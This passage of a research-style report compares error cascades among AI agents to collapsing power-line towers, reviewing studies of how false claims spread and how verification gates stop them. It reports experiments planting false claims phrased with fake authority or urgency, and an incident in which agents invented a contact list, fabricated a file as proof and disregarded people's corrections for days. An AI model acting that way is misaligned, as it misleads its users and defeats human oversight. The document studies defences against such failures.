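When a tower falls, the wires pull on the next tower. One agent can pass an error to another in several forms, and the receiving agent is more likely to notice some than others. The supplier's wrong date, 14 May instead of 28 May, could reach the pump maker's agents as a claim, an instruction, a tool result or an entry in a shared file.

### Four ways to pass on a wrong date

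In the original example, the date is first passed on as a claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides false claims into two kinds, which can overlap. A factuality error contradicts the facts that determine the correct answer to the task. A faithfulness error contradicts the material in front of the agent, or has no support in it. The supplier's agent makes both errors when it reports 14 May, because the shipping record it has just read gives 28 May. One handoff later, the planning agent makes only a factuality error, since its only evidence is a message giving 14 May. Comparing the planning agent's schedule with its inputs would reveal no error, because the schedule accurately repeats the false date in the message.

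By the second handoff, the date has turned into an instruction to order parts and book a crew for the week of 18 May. The ordering agent can carry this out without considering when the motors will arrive. Such faults can do a lot of damage. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a February 2026 study in which researchers introduced 15 types of fault into teams of agents. Faulty instructions and settings were catastrophic. When the researchers told an agent to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally, teams built on GPT-5 scored 6.3 per cent for robustness, while teams built on DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model on most benchmarks, scored 70.6 per cent. Meiklejohn explains that GPT-5 is better at following instructions, including bad ones.

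A tool could also supply the wrong date. The supplier's agent might read the right field when the shipping software has put the departure date there. The agent would then accurately report what it read, and a second query to the same software would return the same date. Only a separate source, such as the carrier, could reveal the mistake.

Finally, the planning agent might write 14 May in a calendar that several agents use. The error can then spread without another message, and an agent that joins the work a week later will still find it. On the other hand, shared records can protect against lost information. In MAS-FIRE, teams with a common pool of messages coped better when one agent lost information, because the others still had it. But the pool would preserve a wrong date just as well.

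### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues built a mathematical model of how one false claim spreads through a team. They count an agent as relying on the claim if the agent's conclusion would fail without the claim, so the planning agent relies on the false date even if its schedule never mentions 14 May. The test is harder to apply to the ordering agent, which may never see the false date.

The model works in rounds, and s_i(t) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The probability that one agent's message causes a reader to adopt the claim in the next round is β. The recovery rate, δ, is the probability that an agent drops the claim again, whether through a correction, a check or simple forgetting. (EPRI's δ, the drop in load between towers, is unrelated.) The update from one round to the next is

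s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that didn't hold it and adopts it now. The chance of adoption, f, depends on every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads:

f_i(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − β × s_j(t)) over all such *j*

Each factor in the product is the chance that one message fails to pass the claim on. Multiplying the factors gives the chance that all the messages fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

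If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one message from a sender that definitely holds the claim has a 37 per cent chance of adopting it. If the agent reads one message from each of four such senders, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 per cent. The formula treats the four messages as independent attempts, even if all four senders copied the claim from the same place.

### When an error grows

At first, when few agents hold the claim, the equation becomes much simpler. Adoption across the team changes by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) each round, so it grows if

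βρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of ones and zeros that records which agent reads which. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the team grows with each extra step, in the long run. If five agents all read one another, a message has four possible next readers at every step, so the number of routes quadruples each time and ρ(A) is 4. In a star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with four workers, who don't contact one another. The number of routes quadruples when messages go from the hub to the workers and stays the same when they return. It therefore quadruples every two steps, which is equivalent to doubling at each step, so ρ(A) is 2.

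In a one-way chain, each agent sends messages only to the next, and the last agent sends to none. No route is longer than the chain, so ρ(A) is zero.

To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a codeword in a team of five agents and counted how many repeated it. The table shows the values of β and δ that best fitted the results. The values of ρ(A) follow from the layouts.

| Layout of five agents | ρ(A) | β | δ | Final share with the codeword | Is βρ(A) greater than δ? |
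|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | No |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| All read all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | Yes |

The chain doesn't meet the growth condition, yet the codeword reached nearly every agent in it. The condition is met only if an error keeps multiplying round after round, and for that the error must be able to return to agents it has already passed. An error can travel the length of a chain without returning, so the condition can't show how far it will spread in a chain, the layout most like a power line. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this, and they report growth margins only for stars and for teams in which all agents read one another.

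Loops don't always make things worse. According to Meiklejohn, MAS-FIRE found one-way pipelines extremely vulnerable, while teams that went back over their work scored 79 to 91 per cent for robustness. A loop gives an error another chance to spread and the agents another chance to correct it. In the codeword tests δ was almost zero, since there was nothing to correct. If the agents can check a claim, δ may be large enough for the loop to help.

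### Ten handoffs in a row

Suppose each agent in a chain reads only the previous agent's work, passes its own work on once and never recovers from an error. If an error survives each handoff with probability β, it survives *n* handoffs with probability βⁿ. When β is 0.92, the error survives five handoffs in 66 per cent of runs and ten in 43 per cent.

Dikshit and colleagues' formula for towers has the same form, but with their *q* of 0.15, the chance of a collapse spreading through ten more towers was only about six in a billion. The agents' figure is much higher because 0.92 is close to 1, and small differences near 1 change the result a lot over ten steps.

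The 43 per cent figure is only an illustration, because 0.92 comes from the codeword test, which used a random string and ran 20 trials on the chain. An agent has no reason to doubt a random string, though it may leave one out as irrelevant. The fitting method also gave all five agents the same starting probability, although the codeword began at one end of the chain. The 0.92 is therefore a value that makes the model's curve match the data, rather than a count of successful handoffs.

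Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs with false claims worded to sound authoritative or urgent. For the two chain-like teams they tested, β was 0.985 and 0.593. Over ten handoffs, these values give survival rates of 86 per cent and about 0.5 per cent.

The second figure is misleading because the later agents in that team read several earlier documents, not just the latest one. If three earlier documents all contain the claim and β is 0.593, the fourth agent has a 93 per cent chance of adopting it. Of the actual runs, 94 per cent ended with a corrupted result. The wires connect a tower directly to only its two neighbours, but an agent near the end of a chain may read documents from every agent before it.

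A newer model handles chains better. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with an added error, and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From these pairs they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a disturbance in its input, then combined the responses along the routes the messages took. In a simple chain where messages pass only forwards, this means multiplying the responses together. An agent with a response of 0.5 halves the disturbance, and one with a response of 1.2 increases it by 20%.

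They tested the method on six team layouts and three base models. Its rankings of the set-ups by sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct regression, which didn't build up the result agent by agent, reached 0.47. The method predicts how far the final text will shift, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

This lends some support to the comparison with towers, because EPRI's method also predicts what happens to a whole line from the load and strength at each tower. But ordinary towers on a line share much the same design, while the agents in a chain have different jobs and may respond very differently, so each agent needs its own measurement.

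### Where the error starts

Xie and colleagues then tested teams of three or four agents in six widely used frameworks, which are software packages for connecting agents. They put a plausible but outdated statement into the first agent's standing instructions and tracked it through the team's work. In five frameworks, every agent used the statement in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

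These results probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the first agent found the statement in its own instructions and had little reason to question it. In a separate experiment, the researchers put a false claim into a message instead. When they worded it plainly, it reached the final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs for every combination of framework and task except the MetaGPT framework on mathematics problems, where the figure was 46.7 per cent.

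Wording made a large difference. When the claim carried false authority or urgency, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks, and in no more than 52 per cent in the sixth, CrewAI. The message from the supplier's agent had no such wording, but a date from a supplier's official system carries some authority of its own.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a star layout, an error planted at the hub affected 100 per cent of the team. An error planted at a worker affected 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. The workers receive their tasks from the hub, so a false statement there reaches all of them, while a worker's error has to get past the hub to reach the others.

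The experiment is good evidence that a hub spreads errors widely, but weaker evidence that it stops workers' errors from spreading. If the percentages are shares of a four-agent team, one affected worker would already make 25 per cent, and both results for workers' errors are lower than that. In many runs, then, the worker must have ignored the statement, or the hub never called on that worker.

An agent that acts as a hub can pass its error to every worker in a single round. If all the pump maker's agents take their dates from the planning agent, a wrong date from that agent does more harm than the same mistake by the agent that orders seals. The closest equivalent on a power line is a tower whose loss releases the wires on both sides, but even then the collapse has to proceed one tower at a time.

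### Do some team designs amplify errors?

Figures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seem to show an even larger effect of team design. The paper compares single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, design and task. The error amplification factor was 17.2 for agents that worked independently, 7.8 for agents that debated as equals, 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator, and 5.1 for teams that combined debate with a coordinator.

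Kim and colleagues estimate the factor of 17.2 from the amount of text in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that failures of coordination create. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed 53 per cent of the tasks on average. Independent teams failed 63 per cent, and teams with a coordinator 54 per cent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general limit that leads to the same conclusion. If each of *n* agents independently makes an error with probability *p*, and a single error spoils the combined result, the probability of failure is at most *n* × *p*. A team would therefore need at least 18 agents to fail 17.2 times as often as one agent.

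The independent agents didn't exchange messages either. A final step joined their answers without comparing them, so their amplification factor, the highest of the four, can't measure errors passing from one agent to the next. These agents mainly lacked a way to catch one another's mistakes. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams, the amplification factor by itself did not predict success (p = 0.658).

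In the same study, the rate of factual errors was 22.7 per cent lower on average when agents checked one another's work than for a single agent. Among independent agents, it was 4.6 per cent higher. Contact between agents can therefore remove errors as well as spread them. But it didn't lead to many more completed tasks. Teams with a coordinator succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time and debating teams 47.7 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for a single agent.

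### A study in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors usually became less serious as they moved along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own.

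The researchers split every answer into separate claims. They compared the claims with reference facts, asked a language model to judge them, and combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

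The two measures moved in different directions partly because the later agents removed material, and an answer can get a better hallucination score by saying less. The researchers matched claims from one answer to the next and found that 35.2 per cent were errors that had been corrected, 19.4 per cent were errors that had become less serious, 21.3 per cent were errors that remained, and 7.3 per cent were errors that had grown worse. Another 11.4 per cent of the claims had disappeared, and in 3.8 per cent an agent had spoiled or removed something that was right.

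The order of the models also accounts for some of the improvement. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, and each model's average exactly matches the average for its position. LLaMA had the lowest hallucination score of the three, so a chain ending with it would tend to show improvement even if the agents did not correct one another.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tested the models in other orders. Chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it answered first, so its score was about 0.09 lower, and therefore better, when it could read two earlier answers. In the main experiment, the score fell by 0.15. Some of that improvement seems to be real, but the 0.15 figure overstates it.

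An automatic judge can also mistake a warning for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that the judge penalised agents in a trip-planning team for reporting a teammate's mistake. If an agent writes that the booking agent has the wrong airport, its output contains the error, but the agent hasn't adopted it. Xie and colleagues excluded explicit rejections from their counts of adopted claims. Any study that includes them will overstate how far errors spread.

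### Errors that an agent can recognise

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between these results. A model that has read thousands of pages about photosynthesis can recognise a false statement about it, but the planning agent can't use general knowledge to check when a particular batch of motors leaves a warehouse. Agents in the framework tests couldn't use general knowledge to catch the outdated statement either, because it concerned the team's own project. It also arrived as an instruction, which made them even less likely to challenge it.

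Jamshidi and colleagues provide some support for this within a single study. Average hallucination scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, at about 0.27, and highest for black holes, at 0.49. Their claim-by-claim figures also allow a rough comparison with β. At a typical handoff, about 29 per cent of claims were errors that stayed the same or got worse, while the equivalent figure for the codeword was 92 per cent. The 29 per cent is a share of all claims, including some that were never false, so the survival rate for errors alone would be somewhat higher.

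Company accounts are less widely known than general knowledge but more widely known than a private delivery date. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. After the first agent had finished, the researchers altered 346 of its figures. They changed amounts of money by 15 to 40 per cent, so many were still plausible. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

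In the chain without checks, 92.2 per cent of the false figures appeared in the second agent's output, 65.9 per cent in the third's and 60.7 per cent in the final report. A constant β of 0.92 would have left 78 per cent after three handoffs. The largest loss came when the writing agent turned the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, probably because it left out many figures to save space. An error can therefore disappear without any agent noticing it, and true figures can disappear in the same way.

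The three studies suggest that errors fade quickly when later agents know the subject, more slowly when the details are specific and plausible, and hardly at all when the error is presented with authority and the agents have nothing to check it against. Some of these differences in persistence may come from the studies' different models and measures, and no one has yet tested all these kinds of error on the same team of agents. The delivery date error is among the more persistent kinds, because the planning agent can't see the shipping record.

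### Old mistakes and new ones

An error can also make an agent more likely to err again. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers for the words given at each turn. The researchers then altered the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

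A record full of mistakes made the model's next addition less reliable. This wasn't just the old error carrying forward, because the researchers counted a step as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

In the experiment, one model read its own earlier answers, so the result doesn't show that one agent's mistakes make another agent careless. If the effect does carry over between agents, a long shared history containing a false claim would be a risk even for an agent that never uses that claim. The closest equivalent on a power line is a tower that has bent without falling and has less strength left for the next load. Teams of agents built on reasoning models may largely avoid the problem.

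### The pull fades, but a claim may not

The first test of the comparison is whether an error weakens with distance, as a collapse does. In EPRI's formula, the load on the tenth tower from the break is about 30 per cent of the load on the first, so a tower that would fall next to the break might stand if it were several spans away.

A false claim can become less likely to survive the further it travels, but one that does survive needn't be any less wrong. If 14 May reaches the tenth agent, it is still two weeks off, and the crew booked for that date will still have no work. β measures the chance that the error arrives, and EPRI's load factor measures how severe it is when it does. Both fall with distance on a power line, but in a chain of agents it may be that only the chance of arrival falls.

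A claim can even become more convincing as agents pass it on. Singh and Pawar describe a case in which Boeing's cost of goods sold is wrongly given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analysing agent calculates an 8.3 per cent increase from the false figure, and the writing agent attributes the increase to supply problems. The reviewing agent then approves the reasoning because the report is internally consistent. The original error was a single number that anyone could look up, but the finished report also contains a trend and an explanation that seem to support it.

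In the tests, a language model auditing without access to the filings flagged 72.0 per cent of the false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9 per cent in the last agent's. This fall may overstate how well the errors became disguised, because the percentages cover all 346 figures, including any that later agents had dropped and the auditor therefore couldn't flag. In the other unchecked chain, about four in ten had dropped out by the end.

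Repetition could have a similar effect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. If the planning, ordering and staffing agents all give 18 May as the assembly date, a fourth agent may treat this as three separate confirmations, although all three rely on the same misread field.

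The engineers' third-tower rule therefore has no obvious equivalent for agents. The first two towers to fall absorb some of the load, but the first two agents to adopt a false date do nothing to weaken the error and may pass a more detailed and persuasive version of it to the third.

No one in either field has tested the two kinds of cascade side by side, but among EPRI's examples, the ice-covered line is probably the closest match to a chain of agents that cannot check a date. The load on that line never fades enough for an ordinary pole to hold.

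## Gates between agents: the closest match to a reinforced tower

A gate is the nearest equivalent of a reinforced tower among agents. Like the tower, it is always in the path and lets normal traffic through. But a gate needs information to do its job, whereas a tower only needs steel strong enough to withstand the pull. The gate has to tell wrong messages from right ones, and the two may look alike.

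### What strength means for a gate

Engineers can state a tower's strength in pounds, and that strength is about the same whether a tornado or a broken fitting caused the pull. The nearest measure for a gate is its miss rate, the share of wrong messages it lets through. This rate depends heavily on who sends the messages and what kind of mistakes they contain.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had language models of different sizes solve school mathematics problems. The same checker, GPT-4o-mini, then judged every solution without seeing the correct answer. It accepted 12 per cent of the wrong solutions from the smallest model and 55 per cent of those from a model 28 times as large. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. An unchanged gate can therefore miss a larger share of errors after a company upgrades the agent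 it checks.

Models also catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. Singh and Pawar altered financial figures and asked four models to find the changes without access to the company filings. Depending on the model, the models found 71 to 98 per cent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that is ten points too high often looks absurd, but a large company's costs could plausibly be 15 per cent higher than they are.

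A gate can also easily achieve a low miss rate by blocking too much. On harder mathematics problems, a stronger checker in Rajput and colleagues' tests missed only about 5 per cent of the wrong solutions. But it rejected 46 per cent of all solutions when only 39 per cent were wrong, which means it rejected about one in seven correct solutions. A reinforced tower doesn't have this problem, because it never interrupts the current on an ordinary day. Measuring a gate's strength therefore requires both its miss rate and its rate of false blocks, and both apply only to a particular sender and kind of error.

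### What a gate needs

Comparing the pump maker's schedule with the supplier's message can't reveal the misread date, so a gate needs evidence from outside the chain of agents.

That evidence can be hard to recognise. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the name of a mailing-list export. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. A gate that searched the shared files would have found the same false evidence, which the chain itself had produced.

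People repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but four agents kept searching for four days, until a person stopped them. The people had been right from the start, but their corrections were only messages, which the agents could disregard. A gate needs the authority to stop a message or an action, whatever the agents on either side conclude.

The gate also shouldn't rely on the sender's account of why the message is right. If the supplier's agent writes that it took the date from the shipping record, the gate has to read the record itself. Senders can also make false claims of authority, and the tests described below show how well that works on agents reviewing their own messages.

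The evidence for hiding the sender's reasoning from a checker is weaker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a model reviewing its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new session that showed only the finished work. Its combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms was 27.1 per cent in the original conversation and 28.6 per cent in the new session, a difference that could be due to chance.

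### A gate that tracks claims

Xie and colleagues built and tested the most fully worked-out gate of this kind, a software message layer that sits between the agents and intercepts every outgoing message. It doesn't change which agent talks to which.

The layer first uses a language model to split the message into claims small enough to check individually. It keeps a record of earlier claims, with each claim's source and time and links showing which claims support or contradict others. The record separates confirmed claims from unverified ones.

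A second, much smaller model compares each new claim with the confirmed ones and labels it green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if it does neither.

The layer handles yellow claims according to the policy the operator has chosen. Under the low-intervention policy, it skips verification and forwards the claim with a warning tag. Under the balanced policy, it verifies yellow claims only if they come from influential agents, such as those that combine other agents' work or make decisions. Under the strict policy, it verifies all of them.

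To verify a claim, the layer searches an outside store of knowledge, and a language model judges the claim against the results. A claim judged true turns green and is added to the confirmed record, while one judged false turns red. If the evidence is inconclusive, the claim stays yellow.

If any claim in the message is red, the layer holds the whole message. It returns the rejected claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. After a limited number of retries, the layer removes any claims that are still red and sends the rest. Claims that are still yellow go through with a high-risk tag so that work doesn't stop.

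### How well it worked

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on teams built with three software frameworks, using tasks in data analysis, mathematics and science questions. In each run they planted one false claim, which was either stated plainly, presented as company policy, or presented as an urgent security matter. The table gives averages across all frameworks, tasks and wordings, with 1,080 runs for each method. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, and they largely determine the cost.

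| Method | Result free of the false claim | Result free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail (screens whole messages for safety) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard (checks which agent may act next) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Message layer, low-intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
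| Message layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Message layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The low-intervention policy provides most of the benefit. The strict policy uses 2.7 times as many tokens and raises the share of clean results by only five percentage points. In a related test without any protection, 2.2 per cent of the results were clean, and a run took 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds.

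AGrail and the routing guard often kept the false claim out of the final result, but mostly by leaving no usable result. Neither was designed to check facts, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. The two middle columns still need to be read together, because a gate can keep out a false claim by stopping the work altogether.

The averages include plainly worded claims, which seldom reached the final result even without protection. For claims presented with false authority or urgency, the message layer kept 86 per cent of results clean under the low-intervention policy and 93 per cent under the strict one. Agents reviewing their own messages kept about 6 per cent clean.

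Performance also varied between frameworks. The worst result was in LangGraph, where the low-intervention policy stopped only 58.3 per cent of the claims worded as company policy. The strict policy raised this to 85 per cent. Against claims worded as security warnings in the same framework, all three policies stopped 76.7 per cent, even though the strict one checked more claims and used nearly three times as many tokens as the low-intervention one.

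Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without the power to block or return messages, the layer still detected false claims, but only 3.1 per cent of results were clean, barely more than with no protection. This version also used more tokens than the others compared. Without the step that screens and verifies claims, 14.4 per cent of results were clean, and without the step that splits messages, 40 per cent were. The first result strongly supports giving gates the authority to stop a message.

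The study doesn't report how often the layer wrongly blocks messages in runs without a planted error, which an operator would need to know before installing it. The nearest evidence is a small test of the model that assigns the colours. The published percentages fit a set of 52 claims, of which only eight had support in the record. The model wrongly marked one of the 44 unsupported claims green, but it recognised only four of the eight supported ones. It is a cautious first filter that sends some supported claims for unnecessary checking.

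### The delivery date at the gate

Suppose the pump maker had installed this layer. The supplier's agent sends a message confirming the order and giving 14 May as the delivery date. The layer splits this into two claims. The order is already in the confirmed record, so the first claim is green. The record contains nothing about the date, so the second is yellow.

Under the low-intervention policy, the date goes through with a warning tag, and the planning agent may build a schedule on it anyway. The balanced policy would probably forward the date too, because the supplier's agent only reports and doesn't decide anything. The layer would check the planning agent's schedule one step later. By then the claim might be "assembly starts on 18 May", which no shipping record can directly confirm or contradict.

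The strict policy checks the date at once. If the layer can read the carrier's booking, it finds 28 May, marks the claim red and returns the message with the right date. If it can't, the claim stays yellow and goes through with a tag. That may be acceptable for a draft schedule, but purchases would still need a gate that waits for the carrier's confirmation.

A false entry in the confirmed record can also block a later correction. Suppose the supplier's shipping software wrongly gives 14 May. If the layer relies on that software, it confirms the date and adds it to the record. When the carrier later reports 28 May, the layer would mark the correct date red because it contradicts a confirmed claim. A reinforced tower with a hidden defect doesn't create this problem, since at worst it fails to stop a collapse.

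### When gate and sender share a weakness

A gate built on a language model can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. This is a common-cause failure, like two guy cables with the same corroded grip.

Suppose two gates in a row each miss 10 per cent of wrong messages. If their misses are unrelated, the second gate catches 90 per cent of those the first missed, so only 1 per cent pass both. If they miss exactly the same messages, the second gate adds nothing, and 10 per cent pass.

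Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each gate misses a share *m* of wrong messages, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that passes both is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With *m* at 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, 3.7 per cent of wrong messages pass both gates, almost four times as many as with independent gates. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. The first gate removes the easy errors, so those that reach the second are the kind that such gates tend to accept. Han concludes that operators gain more from making gates different than from adding similar ones.

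In Singh and Pawar's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 altered figures and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If the misses had been independent, the two models would have had about 23 in common. They had 45 in common, a correlation of about 0.33. Qwen3.5, a better model, also missed 45 by itself.

Shared training may not be the main reason for that overlap. Neither model had the company filings, and a plausible false figure is hard for any reader to spot. Using a different model doesn't solve this problem, and it also doesn't help if both models rely on the same wrong source, as Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*.

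### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Two large studies in 2025 found that models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

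A gate that answers the question itself and compares the results can reveal an error even when its own answer is wrong, provided the two wrong answers differ. If they match, the error looks like confirmation. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose pattern of answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per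 cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. At a correlation of 0.56, two gates that each miss 10 per cent would together let through 6 per cent.

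In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

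These studies measured different things, and none used messages between agents, so their correlations don't apply directly to the delivery date. But they all indicate that a gate from another company isn't independent. An operator who multiplies two miss rates will overestimate the protection, possibly by several times.

### What the gate rests on

Gates differ most in where their information comes from. The table compares four kinds by what each would do with the wrong delivery date.

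| The gate rests on | With the 14 May date, it would | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Pass it, unless the rule compares two dates | Errors that the rule doesn't describe |
| A lookup in a source | Stop it, if the source is independent and correct | Missing, outdated or wrong sources |
| A different model without a source | Probably pass it | Plausible details and shared mistakes |
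| A person | Stop it, if the person contacts the carrier | Limited time and attention |

A fixed rule is ordinary program code, such as a check that a field contains a date or that a piece of software passes its tests. It takes very little computation and gives the same result every time. *VReAct* (2026) reserves the word "gate" for checks of this kind, which the agent cannot get past after a rejection. It also notes that they miss any error the rule doesn't cover. A rule that only checks for a valid date would accept 14 May even if the correct date was different.

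Fixed rules catch more errors when agents use better forms. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a travel-booking agent that receives a form with no departure airport has to stop and ask, whereas a plain-language request would have let it guess. The pump maker could require separate fields for the dispatch and delivery dates. The supplier's agent might then have entered 14 May in both, and a rule that motors need at least a day in transit would have stopped the message. If the agent had entered two different wrong dates, the rule would have passed them.

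Checking figures against reference data has produced the clearest gain. Singh and Pawar put a program that does this after each of the first three agents in their chain. These gates cut the share of false figures that survived to the final report from 60.7 to 16.2 per cent. When the same program ran only at the end, 58.4 per cent survived, because no agent remained to correct them. The three gates added about 0.9 seconds in total and needed no language model.

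The gates made 266 interventions, and only one removed a correct figure. But in 87 cases the next agent failed to use the correction, which left a gap in the report. A language model rated the reports 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 when the check came only at the end. The rating did not measure whether the figures were true.

These results are close to the best case for a lookup. The researchers had reference figures for the questions, and every altered dollar amount was at least 15 per cent off. The gates allowed differences of up to 2 per cent, so an error within that margin could have passed. Most businesses have no ready list of correct answers for everything their agents write.

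Having a different model check the work is the easiest gate to add, but also the least predictable. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family often helps more than self-checking, and that stronger models are worse at checking themselves but better at checking other families. In tests with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they weren't told whose it was.

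Song tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another company, found 56.7 per cent. This wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from using a different model. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model.

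This is in some tension with the findings of Hossain and colleagues, who report that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models. The smaller models are more independent but wrong much more often. A majority vote across both groups was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. A gate needs to be good at finding errors as well as different from the sender.

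Agents called "reviewers" often have neither a source to check against nor the power to hold a message back. The reviewers in Xie and colleagues' teams didn't reliably stop the outdated statement, and Singh and Pawar's reviewer had no access to the filings. Such an agent is like another suspension tower, and would need both the source and the power to act as a reinforced one.

People's errors are more independent. On Kohli's measure, human annotators provided as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. A person can also phone the carrier and ask. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review, and a person who approves hundreds of schedules a day is unlikely to call about each one. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Singh and Pawar tested a person as the gate. The pump maker could sensibly have a person approve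 purchases above a certain amount, with the carrier's confirmation on the same screen.

### A gate doesn't have to be perfect

All these gates miss some errors, but a gate is still worth including if the damage it prevents outweighs the resources it uses. Utilities likewise build reinforced towers without proof that every one will hold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the pump maker receives 1,000 delivery dates a year and 20 are wrong. Each wrong date costs $5,000 in idle crews and early purchases. A gate that misses 30 per cent of the errors stops 14 of them and saves $70,000. Wrongly holding 2 per cent of the correct dates, at $50 each for the delay, would cost about $1,000. The gate is clearly worth having, although six wrong dates still get through and cost $30,000.

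The calculation depends on the gate's miss rate. The operator can't learn this from the gate's records, because a missed error looks the same there as a correct message. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, the checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3 per cent throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. To measure the miss rate, the operator has to send the gate errors that somebody else has already identified, much as engineers load a tower until it fails. Those errors should resemble the ones that the agents in front of the gate make.

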